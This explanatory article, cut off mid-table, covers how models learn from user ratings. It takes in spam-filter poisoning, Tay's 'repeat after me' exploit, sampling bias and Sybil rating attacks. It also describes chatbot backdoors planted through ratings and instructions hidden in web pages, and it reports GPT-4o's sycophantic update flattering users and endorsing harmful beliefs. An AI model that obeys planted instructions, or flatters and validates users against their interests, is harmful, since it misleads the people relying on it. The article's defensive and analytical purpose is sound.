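# Garbage in, garbage out when models learn from their users

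## How models learn from users and what can go wrong

Many computer systems learn from the people who use them. An email program learns from the messages its owner marks as junk, a video site from what viewers click on, and a chatbot from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Each of these is a training signal, meaning any input from people (a label, a rating, a comparison, an example text) that moves a model towards or away from some behaviour during training. A system that learns from poor signals will behave poorly. Programmers have long called this "garbage in, garbage out".

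The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" dates from the 1950s. People usually credit it to George Fuechsel, an early IBM programmer, and a syndicated 1957 newspaper article about US Army mathematicians brought it to a wider public. The idea is older. Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in the nineteenth century, recalled in his memoirs being asked twice whether his machine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures.

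In an ordinary program, a bad input affects only its own output. If a clerk enters the wrong hours for one employee, only that employee's payslip is wrong, and correcting the entry fixes it. In a learning system, the input changes the program itself. Training stores the effect of each rating in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers to every user. A false rating from one person can therefore change the answer another person gets after the next round of training, even to a question that nobody rated. Deleting the false rating from the database afterwards does not change the trained model.

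### From labels and ratings to behaviour

A spam filter is about the simplest system that learns from its users. It is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories after seeing examples that people have labelled. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how SpamBayes, a popular filter, turned labels into decisions. If a word appears in a share s of the messages labelled spam and a share h of those labelled legitimate, its raw score is s / (s + h). The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of a new message's most informative words into one number between 0 and 1. By default it delivers anything up to 0.15, treats anything above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest "unsure".

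Later mail can change such a score even when every label is correct. Suppose a company has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 90 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1, so the word makes a message look less like spam. Now a spammer sends 100 more messages that all contain "invoice", and the company correctly labels them as spam. The word now occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.53. Every genuine invoice that arrives afterwards looks a little more like spam.

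Language models, the systems behind chatbots, take more steps. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually train it further on example answers that people wrote. Then comes preference tuning, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rated higher. In the classic version, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers use thousands of such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would score an answer. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and a standard formula turns two of these numbers into a prediction:

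probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model strays far from the original, because reinforcement learning finds whatever scores highest, including answers the reward model overrates. This stage can amplify a small error in the ratings.

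Other methods don't need a reward model. Developers can tune the model directly on comparisons, raising the probability of the answer people chose relative to the one they rejected, with the original model as the reference point. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't require pairs of answers. Developers can raise the probability of answers that got a thumbs-up and lower the probability of those that got a thumbs-down, or they can train a reward model to predict the ratings. All of these methods reward whatever raters approve of, which may differ from what is good for them, as OpenAI found with its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

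### Three ways for ratings to go wrong

An invented chatbot, called the example assistant, makes the possible failures easier to compare. It has 1,000,000 users, who can rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. Of these users, 999,000 are honest, and 1% of them, or 9,990 people, leave a rating in a given month. The other 1,000 accounts are hostile and always rate. If every rater leaves one rating, the hostile accounts are 0.1% of the users but supply 9.1% of the ratings (1,000 out of 10,990).

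Even without the hostile accounts, ratings can mislead the company. It wants the assistant to suit its honest users in general, who are its target population, the people whose judgements the model is meant to reflect. Suppose the 9,990 who rate are mostly enthusiasts who enjoy long, chatty answers, while most of the 989,010 who stay silent would prefer two sentences. The assistant then grows more long-winded for everyone, even though every rating is sincere and attentive. This problem is called unrepresentative input. Ten times as many ratings from the same enthusiasts would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

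Careless input comes from people who answer without paying attention but don't mean to mislead, such as a user who taps either thumb to clear the buttons from the screen. Random taps weaken the signal more than they bias it. If attentive users approve of one answer 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, and a fifth of all raters tap at random, the overall approval rates become 74% and 42%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 32, but the better answer is still ahead. Careless habits do more harm when they are consistent. For example, raters who always pick the answer on the left will favour whatever the company puts there.

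Manipulated input comes from people who want a particular result. The 1,000 hostile accounts might give a thumbs-up to every answer that recommends a certain brand of vitamin pills and a thumbs-down to every answer that suggests seeing a doctor. These raters may read more carefully than anyone else on the service, so an attention test would not exclude them. A representative group of users may still rate carelessly. A thumbs-up looks the same in the database whoever gave it, and fixing one problem, whether manipulation, carelessness or an unrepresentative group of users, can leave the other two in place.

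### Poisoning and its aims

Security researchers use the word poisoning for deliberately placing inputs in training data to change what a model learns. An attacker can also mislead a model while it is in use, without changing it. A user of the example assistant could type an instruction to praise the vitamin brand, or a company could hide the same instruction in a web page that the assistant looks up when someone asks about vitamins. The typed instruction affects one conversation, while the web page can affect many, but only those in which the assistant reads it, and only until the page is removed. Poisoned ratings change the model's parameters, so the preference for the brand remains without any instruction or web page, and the company has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy to remove it.

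A temporary deception can become a lasting one if the company collects the conversations in which the planted web page fooled the assistant and trains the next version on them. To judge whether user data is safe, a trainer therefore needs to know what the model had read when it produced an answer, as well as how people rated that answer.

Poisoning attacks have different aims, which affect how easily people notice them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies the attacks partly by aim. Some attackers want the model to perform badly across the board. A simple way to do this is to mislabel training examples, though it may require mislabeling a large percentage of the data. Such attacks usually show up in ordinary measures of performance, since accuracy falls for everybody.

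Targeted poisoning changes one belief or behaviour and leaves the rest alone. An assistant that pushes one brand of vitamins but otherwise answers as before would pass most general tests, and Vassilev and colleagues call this sort of attack "notoriously challenging" to defend against. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the learned behaviour appears only when a particular cue is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier sorted normal pictures correctly but put any picture with the patch into the class the researchers had chosen. A chatbot's cue could be an odd phrase in a question, and a tester who never types it will see nothing wrong. Experiments on poisoned feedback have planted backdoors of this kind through ratings.

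### Attacks on spam filters

Spam filters had these problems long before chatbots did. At a 2004 conference at MIT, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on his own spam filter, POPFile. He described them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), a later review of the early research. The first attack added random words to a short spam message in the hope that some would look innocent to the filter. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second added a hidden remote image that signaled when a message had reached the reader, and used those signals to train a second filter on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to one person, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that person's filter. Blocking remote images was enough to stop this attack.

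He called both attacks poisoning, as people in the field then did, but neither depended on changing what the recipient's filter had learned, and only the attacker's own filter had to learn anything. In the same year Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University in Canada, tried something closer to what poisoning means now. They added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Precision, the share of messages classed as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The poisoned filter sent more legitimate mail to the junk folder.

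It was unclear at the time how worried people should be about poisoning. Graham-Cumming noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter said it worked, while the makers of filters like his said it did not. He then tested a new attack on a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts. He fed it 341,700 junk messages, each containing one random eight-letter word, to dilute the scores of all spam words. The share of real spam the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, letting through 101 more of the 3,417 spam messages. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

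Nelson and colleagues had a much larger effect with far fewer messages by sending SpamBayes spam that contained entire dictionaries, so that ordinary words picked up bad scores. With about 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 (1%), the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. This helps spammers, because a user who turns the filter off sees all the spam. In a targeted version, the attacker tried to block one expected message, such as a rival's bid to a client, by guessing some of its words. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter classified 60% of the target messages differently.

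The researchers noted that the 1% figure counts messages, and that the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. A company that checked message length might have caught the attack, though the researchers thought an attacker could adapt. The result is stronger evidence that poisoning is practical than that it is hard to defend against. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 several large campaigns sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter.

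### Tay

The best-known case of a chatbot that users turned bad is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter and other services on 23 March 2016. It imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman. It was soon posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after the launch. Tay is weaker evidence than its fame suggests that hostile users can retrain a chatbot in an afternoon, though people often cite it as proof.

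Microsoft presented Tay as a system that learned. Its launch pitch, quoted by Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and after the trouble began the company first said that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns". Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people who had exploited a vulnerability. It did not explain what the vulnerability was or how much of the abuse went into material that Tay later reused.

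Much of the abuse Tay posted was copied from users. Anyone could make Tay post any sentence by telling it to "repeat after me", and users of the message board 4chan shared the trick. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and attributed many of the nastiest to this command. Tay could have repeated those sentences without learning anything from them.

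Tay also wrote some offensive tweets without the command. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, this was a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. That is possible, but Microsoft had also built Tay on a large amount of public text, and a program that combines phrases from such text can link Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism without help from trolls. Tay also didn't consistently express its attackers' views. The Verge noted that within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and also declared "i love feminism now".

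Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the first real-world example of poisoning, and say that Microsoft updated it in real time from its conversations. They may be right, but the public tweets cannot show how much of Tay's behaviour came from those updates. To find out, someone would have to compare Tay's answers to the same neutral questions before and after the attack, or trace particular phrases through its stored data. The right repair also depended on the answer. Removing the "repeat after me" command would have immediately stopped the tweets that copied users' words, but anything Tay had learned from users would have stayed in the system until Microsoft removed it or restored an earlier version.

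## Choosing whose judgements to learn from

The company behind the example assistant wants to suit its honest users in general, but it must still choose whether to count people or conversations. Suppose it has 1,000,000 honest users, rounded up, and 200,000 of them use the assistant daily and have 30 conversations a month, while the other 800,000 have two. Daily users are then 20% of the people but account for 79% of the conversations. If 70% of daily users and 15% of occasional users like long answers, only 26% of users like them, but those users hold 58% of the conversations. The company should therefore shorten the answers if it counts people and leave them long if it counts conversations, and more data won't settle which count is right.

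A trainer has to write down the target population before collecting judgements. The description should cover whose judgements count, whether to count by person or by conversation, and what question people are answering. Users can say whether they liked an answer about a vitamin dose, but a pharmacist can better judge whether the dose is safe.

The description also needs a date, because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and covered models that had not changed in that time. In fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to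 23.3%. The same voters grew harsher, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The study identifies voters by network address, so a "voter" could be a household or an office. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. A company that pools last year's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with this year's is therefore mixing two standards, while choices between two answers seem to stay comparable for longer.

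### Ways of drawing a sample

In a random sample, chance decides who is included, with probabilities that the company knows. The company could use a random number generator to pick 2,000 accounts from its user list and invite their owners to rate some answers. This design needs a list that covers the target population and replies from most of the people invited. It doesn't need a theory about users' tastes, because enthusiasts are no more likely to be picked than anyone else. If 1,000 people reply and they resemble the rest, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, whether the service has one million users or a hundred million.

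A stratified random sample draws separately from each group. The company might invite 1,000 daily and 1,000 occasional users, then count each occasional user's answer four times as heavily to restore the true proportions. This gives a clearer view of a small group, but the company has to know how large each group is.

Survey firms offer a cheaper option, a panel of people who have signed up to answer questions for money. The client sets quotas for age, sex and so on, and the firm fills them. The client has to assume that a 60-year-old who signs up for paid online tasks has the same tastes as one who doesn't.

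Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce a self-selected sample. It represents the target population only if users' decision to respond is unrelated to what they think of the model's answer. That is unlikely, because people press the buttons when an answer has annoyed or delighted them.

### How a slight tendency becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much damage such a link does. If n people respond out of a population of N, then

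error = correlation between responding and the answer × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation of the answer

The error is the average among those who responded minus the average for everyone. The correlation is calculated across all N people, between what each person would answer and a number that is 1 if they responded and 0 if they didn't. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ. If a share p of people would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, it is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at an even split.

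The formula is an identity, so it holds however the company collected its sample. The gap between the responders' average and everyone's average equals the covariance of responding and the answer, divided by the response rate f = n/N (the share of those able to respond who do). A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of responding is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f), or √((N − n)/n).

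Suppose half of the assistant's million honest users are satisfied and half are not. If 0.5% of satisfied users and 1.5% of dissatisfied users respond, the company receives 2,500 thumbs up and 7,500 thumbs down. It concludes that 25% of users are satisfied instead of 50%, an error of −0.25. The middle term of the identity is √(990,000/10,000), or 9.95, and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correlation must be about −0.05.

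A random sample of four people would be as accurate as the company's 10,000 ratings, since its typical error is 0.5/√4, also 0.25. Yet the usual formula would give the company's result a margin of error of plus or minus 0.9 points. If both groups responded ten times as often, the company would have 100,000 ratings and still see 25%. Its estimate would be no more accurate, but the reported margin would shrink to 0.3 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

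A correlation of −0.05 is large for this kind of data. With a 1% response rate and an even split of opinion, the correlation can't go beyond about 0.10 in either direction, and it reaches that limit only if every rater is on the same side. Random sampling from a million people typically produces a correlation of about 0.001. For a large online survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump, a tenth as large as −0.05. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, give an estimate only about as accurate as 400 random answers would. A gap of a tenth of a percentage point between the response rates of Trump's supporters and other voters is enough to produce that correlation.

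A large voluntary dataset can be more accurate than a small random survey. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a random survey that invites 1% and gets responses from 60% of them. The records give the better estimate unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. Ratings from 1% of users fall far short of that coverage.

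The identity assumes that people's answers are true, so it doesn't describe careless or hostile ratings. The company also can't use it to work out how wrong its figures are without an outside figure to compare them with. Everyone in the ratings database responded, so the database alone contains no direct information on how responders differ from silent users.

### Vaccination surveys as a test

Such outside figures are rare, but one exists for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. The errors are from mid-May 2021.

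| Survey | How it found people | Answers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to Facebook users in their news feeds | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by post from random addresses | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the quarter of a million weekly answers from Facebook users were less informative than ten random answers would have been. The margins of error for the small Axios-Ipsos survey included the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves. Ipsos had given tablets and internet access to panel members who lacked them, and about half of the people it invited to a wave replied. Even the 10% error that the researchers allowed for in the official count is too small to explain gaps of 14 and 17 points.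 Axios-Ipsos also worded its question differently, so recruitment may not be the only reason it did better.

The two big surveys misestimated the vaccination rate and also overstated how fast it was rising. A company that knows its approval rate is wrong therefore can't simply trust the rate's ups and downs.

Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with official vaccination figures for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 surveys were off by more than chance would explain. In India, as in the United States, a larger survey was less accurate than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a survey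 with a median of 25,000 responses, against 14% for a designed survey of 2,700.

People who get vaccinated may also be more likely to answer health surveys, which would make vaccination rates unusually hard to estimate from surveys. The link between liking a chatbot and rating it could be weaker or stronger than that, and nobody has an official count of satisfied chatbot users to check against.

### Who rates chatbots, and who labels for pay

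Ratings are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks in the spring of 2025. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 messages and answers, or 0.6%, and 2% of their conversations included a rating. The example assistant's 1% is a share of users rather than messages, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but both services get almost no feedback on most of what they do.

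The developers showed their mood more often in their next messages. A language model labelled about 8% of these messages as positive or negative in tone, mostly negative, and its labels matched those of human readers on 75% of a hand-checked sample. This gives the company more to learn from, though people who complain to a coding tool are also self-selected.

Companies have reason to think that users who rate responses differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes users who give thumbs ratings as "a self-selected subset" and suggests that they may rate mainly the exchanges that went very well or very badly. It warns against comparing rates in this data with rates in ordinary traffic, but still treats trends within the data as informative. The vaccination surveys are a reason to be cautious about relying on those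 trends.

Operators of public comparison sites often know even less about their voters. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's site, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The voters are volunteers who need no account and leave no name or email address. Science, technology and education made up 32% of the topics, perhaps because schools use the site heavily. A national digital skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. If they come, the rankings could shift towards students' tastes without any individual's preferences changing.

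For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics, and had them compare 28 chatbots. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups, so a site with mostly young voters would have overrated it. The three researchers work at Prolific, the company that supplied and paid the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. The participants had also volunteered for paid online work, so they weren't a random sample, even with quotas.

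Paying people to label data replaces one unusual group with another. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) collected what AI developers have published about the people they hire. The labellers for Anthropic's 2022 work on preference tuning all lived in the US. 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says only that it works with several data work platforms, which find and manage the workers. Researchers who recruit on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, get a similar group. When *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) collected chat sessions there in the winter of 2024–25, most participants were White, in their twenties to forties, and had a bachelor's degree, and 60% were men.

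More recent figures are hard to find. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, but lists who these people are as an open question. Academic papers often omit such details too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers frequently said how they had recruited labellers, but often left out their backgrounds, pay and language skills. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 29 papers on question-answering tests and found that 17 gave no demographic information about the people involved, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. A trainer who buys labels should ask the supplier for these details at the start,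 since they will probably be impossible to reconstruct later.

### Reweighting, and how to check it

A company that knows which groups are missing from its ratings can try to correct for this by working out the result within each group, then averaging those results according to each group's true share of the population. Petrova and colleagues did this with census figures.

Suppose daily users of the example assistant respond at a rate of 4% and occasional users at 0.25%. The company receives 8,000 ratings from daily users and 2,000 from occasional users. Among the raters, 70% of daily users and 30% of occasional users like long answers, so the unweighted average is 62%. Weighting the groups by their true shares of users, 20% daily and 80% occasional, lowers the average to 38%, which means the majority prefers short answers.

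The result is much closer to the truth but still wrong. Only 15% of all occasional users like long answers, so the right figure is 26%. Reweighting assumes that within each group the people who respond resemble those who don't, but here the few occasional users who rate answers are keener on long ones than the rest. If dissatisfied users of every age respond three times as often as satisfied ones, weighting by age will not reduce the error.

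The big vaccination surveys had this problem. Only 14% of the Household Pulse respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. The Census Bureau corrected for education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May 2021. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the small Axios-Ipsos survey with only the age and gender adjustments used for the Facebook survey. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so most of the smaller survey's accuracy came from careful recruitment.

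Reweighting makes the results noisier even when its assumption holds. In the example, each occasional user's rating counts 16 times as much as a daily user's, so a few people's quirks have a large effect. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the 10,000 weighted ratings carry as much information as about 3,100 equally weighted ones.

A small random panel can test the assumption. The company invites 2,000 randomly chosen users to rate the same kinds of answers in the same month, with the same buttons. If half of each group replies, it hears from about 200 daily and 800 occasional users. It then compares the panel with ordinary raters within each group. Among occasional users it would find 15% in the panel and 30% in the ratings, and with 800 replies chance would rarely account for more than 2 or 3 points of that gap. This would show that the company's weighting has failed for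 occasional users. The company can also put the panel's figure into Meng's identity to calculate the correlation for its own service. It should repeat the exercise regularly, because the same measure of bias grew over a few months in the big American surveys.

The panel can also mislead, because half the people invited didn't reply. If 26% of those who replied like long answers and nothing is known about the rest, the true figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from 13% to 63%. The real uncertainty is usually much smaller, but the company should check by picking some of the non-responders at random and trying harder to reach them, with a payment or a phone call. If their answers match the earlier ones, the panel is probably sound. It can then also serve as a trusted sample, a small set of checked inputs that helps limit the influence of other ratings on the model.

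### What self-selection gives an attacker

Hostile raters never forget to respond. Let q be the share of accounts that are hostile and r the response rate among honest users. If every hostile account responds and each rater leaves one rating, then

hostile share of ratings = q / (q + (1 − q)r)

In the example assistant, q is 0.1% and r is 1%, which gives 9.1%. Because so few honest users rate, the attackers have about 91 times as much influence as they would if everyone rated. An attacker who can't add accounts would gain just as much from anything that makes honest people rate less, such as a hard-to-find rating button.

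Open rating also lets attackers choose what to rate. If 1% of honest ratings concern vitamins, that is about 100 a month. A thousand hostile accounts that each rated one vitamin answer that month would supply 91% of the ratings on that subject.

Reweighting can increase attackers' influence. Suppose the 1,000 hostile accounts behave like occasional users, who rarely rate, and submit one rating each. Honest users in that group submit 2,000 ratings, so the attackers supply a third of the group's ratings. Since the company gives the group 80% of the total weight, the attackers get 27% of the influence, about three times their share of the unweighted ratings.

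Random invitations remove most of these advantages. The attackers can't volunteer for the panel, and the company decides which answers its members see. Among 2,000 randomly chosen accounts, about two will be hostile. If both of them and half of the honest invitees respond, the hostile share is 0.2%. The table shows the hostile share for different numbers of hostile accounts alongside the 999,000 honest ones.

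| Hostile accounts | Open ratings, 1% of honest users respond | Random panel, 5% respond | Random panel, 50% respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 90.9% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

If only 1% of the honest invitees reply, the hostile share returns to 9.1% and the panel is no better than the open buttons. A low response rate also brings back ordinary self-selection bias. The Household Pulse sent roughly a million invitations to randomly chosen households, but fewer than one in ten led to an answer, and it was 14 points off. Paying people for their time, sending reminders and asking only a few questions are therefore security measures as well as good survey practice.

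Free accounts are the harder problem. A random sample of accounts is a random sample of people only if each person has about one account. An attacker who opened 100,000 fake accounts (called Sybil accounts) would receive about a tenth of the invitations and supply a sixth of the answers, even if half the honest invitees replied. Detection can remove some of the fakes, but no sampling method can reveal that two accounts belong to the same person.

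Chatbot Arena shows how hard it is to choose whose judgements to learn from when a service is open to everyone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the site screens for bots and malicious users and limits the number of votes from each network address. It also cites research showing that attackers could easily work out which model had written an answer and vote accordingly.

The example company has more options because it keeps a list of accounts. It can draw its panel only from accounts that were active before it announced the panel, so opening new ones brings no immediate benefit. It could require a verified phone number, which makes each fake account cost money but excludes people who won't give their number. Inviting only paying subscribers would make a large attack expensive, but the company would then learn what subscribers want, which may differ from what free users want.

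## Deciding how much weight user ratings should carry

Suppose the example company solves its sampling problem, so that every rating comes from an honest, attentive and representative user. The ratings can still make the assistant worse, because a thumbs-up records what someone thought of an answer just after reading it. A user who asks whether a vitamin is safe to take with her blood pressure pills usually can't tell if the answer is right. If it is wrong, she may find out weeks later or never. The company therefore has to decide how much weight to give ratings relative to other measures of quality, such as a pharmacist's checks.

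### What a rating leaves out

The clearest evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or validate them more than it should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those given the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers higher in quality, by 9% according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the sycophantic one.

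Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, used a language model to flag chats that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement or take over a personal decision. It found that flagged chats got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than chats in general. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when users notice it. The evidence is only suggestive, since each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

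### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to a bad release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company trained and checked the update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

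Before the release, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. In an A/B test, where some users get the new model and others keep the old one, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

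OpenAI then went with the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". It judges A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings, so the same kind of data that helped train the model also helped decide whether to release it. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that flatters more will do better in both training and A/B tests.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful and delusional statements. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

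In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer, more careful account, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the flattery. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It also saw memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

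The case doesn't show that ratings alone caused the problem. To establish that, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with one change removed at a time, and it didn't report doing so. The case is stronger evidence about the release process. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to what its expert testers notice.

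### How a combined reward changes sides

Simple arithmetic shows how a new signal can overturn an old one. Suppose the example company scores each answer as a weighted average of a primary reward, based on expert checks, and a rating reward, which predicts how users would rate it. If w is the weight on ratings, then

total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × rating reward

Raising the weight on user ratings by five percentage points can reverse what a model learns. For example, a user asks whether a large dose of vitamins will cure his tiredness. An honest answer suggests seeing a doctor, and scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on ratings. A flattering answer praises his research and endorses the plan, and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the primary reward has the rest, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w, which are equal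 when w is about 29%. At a weight of 25%, the honest answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.675. At 30%, the flattering one does, 0.69 to 0.68.

In general, the flattering answer wins when w is greater than

lead on primary reward / (lead on primary reward + lead on ratings)

where the honest answer has the lead on the primary reward and the flattering one has the lead on ratings. The limit therefore differs from question to question. If a user asks who was to blame for a quarrel, the experts may barely be able to separate the two answers and score them 0.70 and 0.68. With the same gap in ratings as before, the flattering answer wins once ratings have 4% of the weight. A weight that is safe for questions about vitamins can be far too high for personal advice, where the primary reward has little to go on.

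The balance can also shift toward ratings while their weight stays the same. Suppose ratings have 25% and the primary reward 75%, so the honest vitamin answer wins. The company then adds a reward for up-to-date information and gives it 20%, which cuts the primary reward to 55%. Both answers are equally up to date, so the new reward adds the same amount to each. Without that amount, the flattering answer now wins by 0.555 to 0.54. OpenAI has described a weakened primary reward, which fits this pattern, but it hasn't published its weights.

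Even the stated weights can mislead about which reward has more influence. Suppose primary scores mostly lie between 0.7 and 0.8, while rating scores run from 0.1 to 0.9. A 25% weight on ratings can then move the total by 0.20, while a 75% weight on the primary reward can move it by only 0.075. Ratings would then determine most comparisons. The company should put the scores on a common scale, or at least multiply each weight by the spread of its scores, before judging which reward dominates.

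### Meta's test of different weights

Meta has published an experiment with real users in which only the weight on ratings changed (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). The ratings were the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both based on expert labellers' judgements. The weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

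| Weight on Love | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
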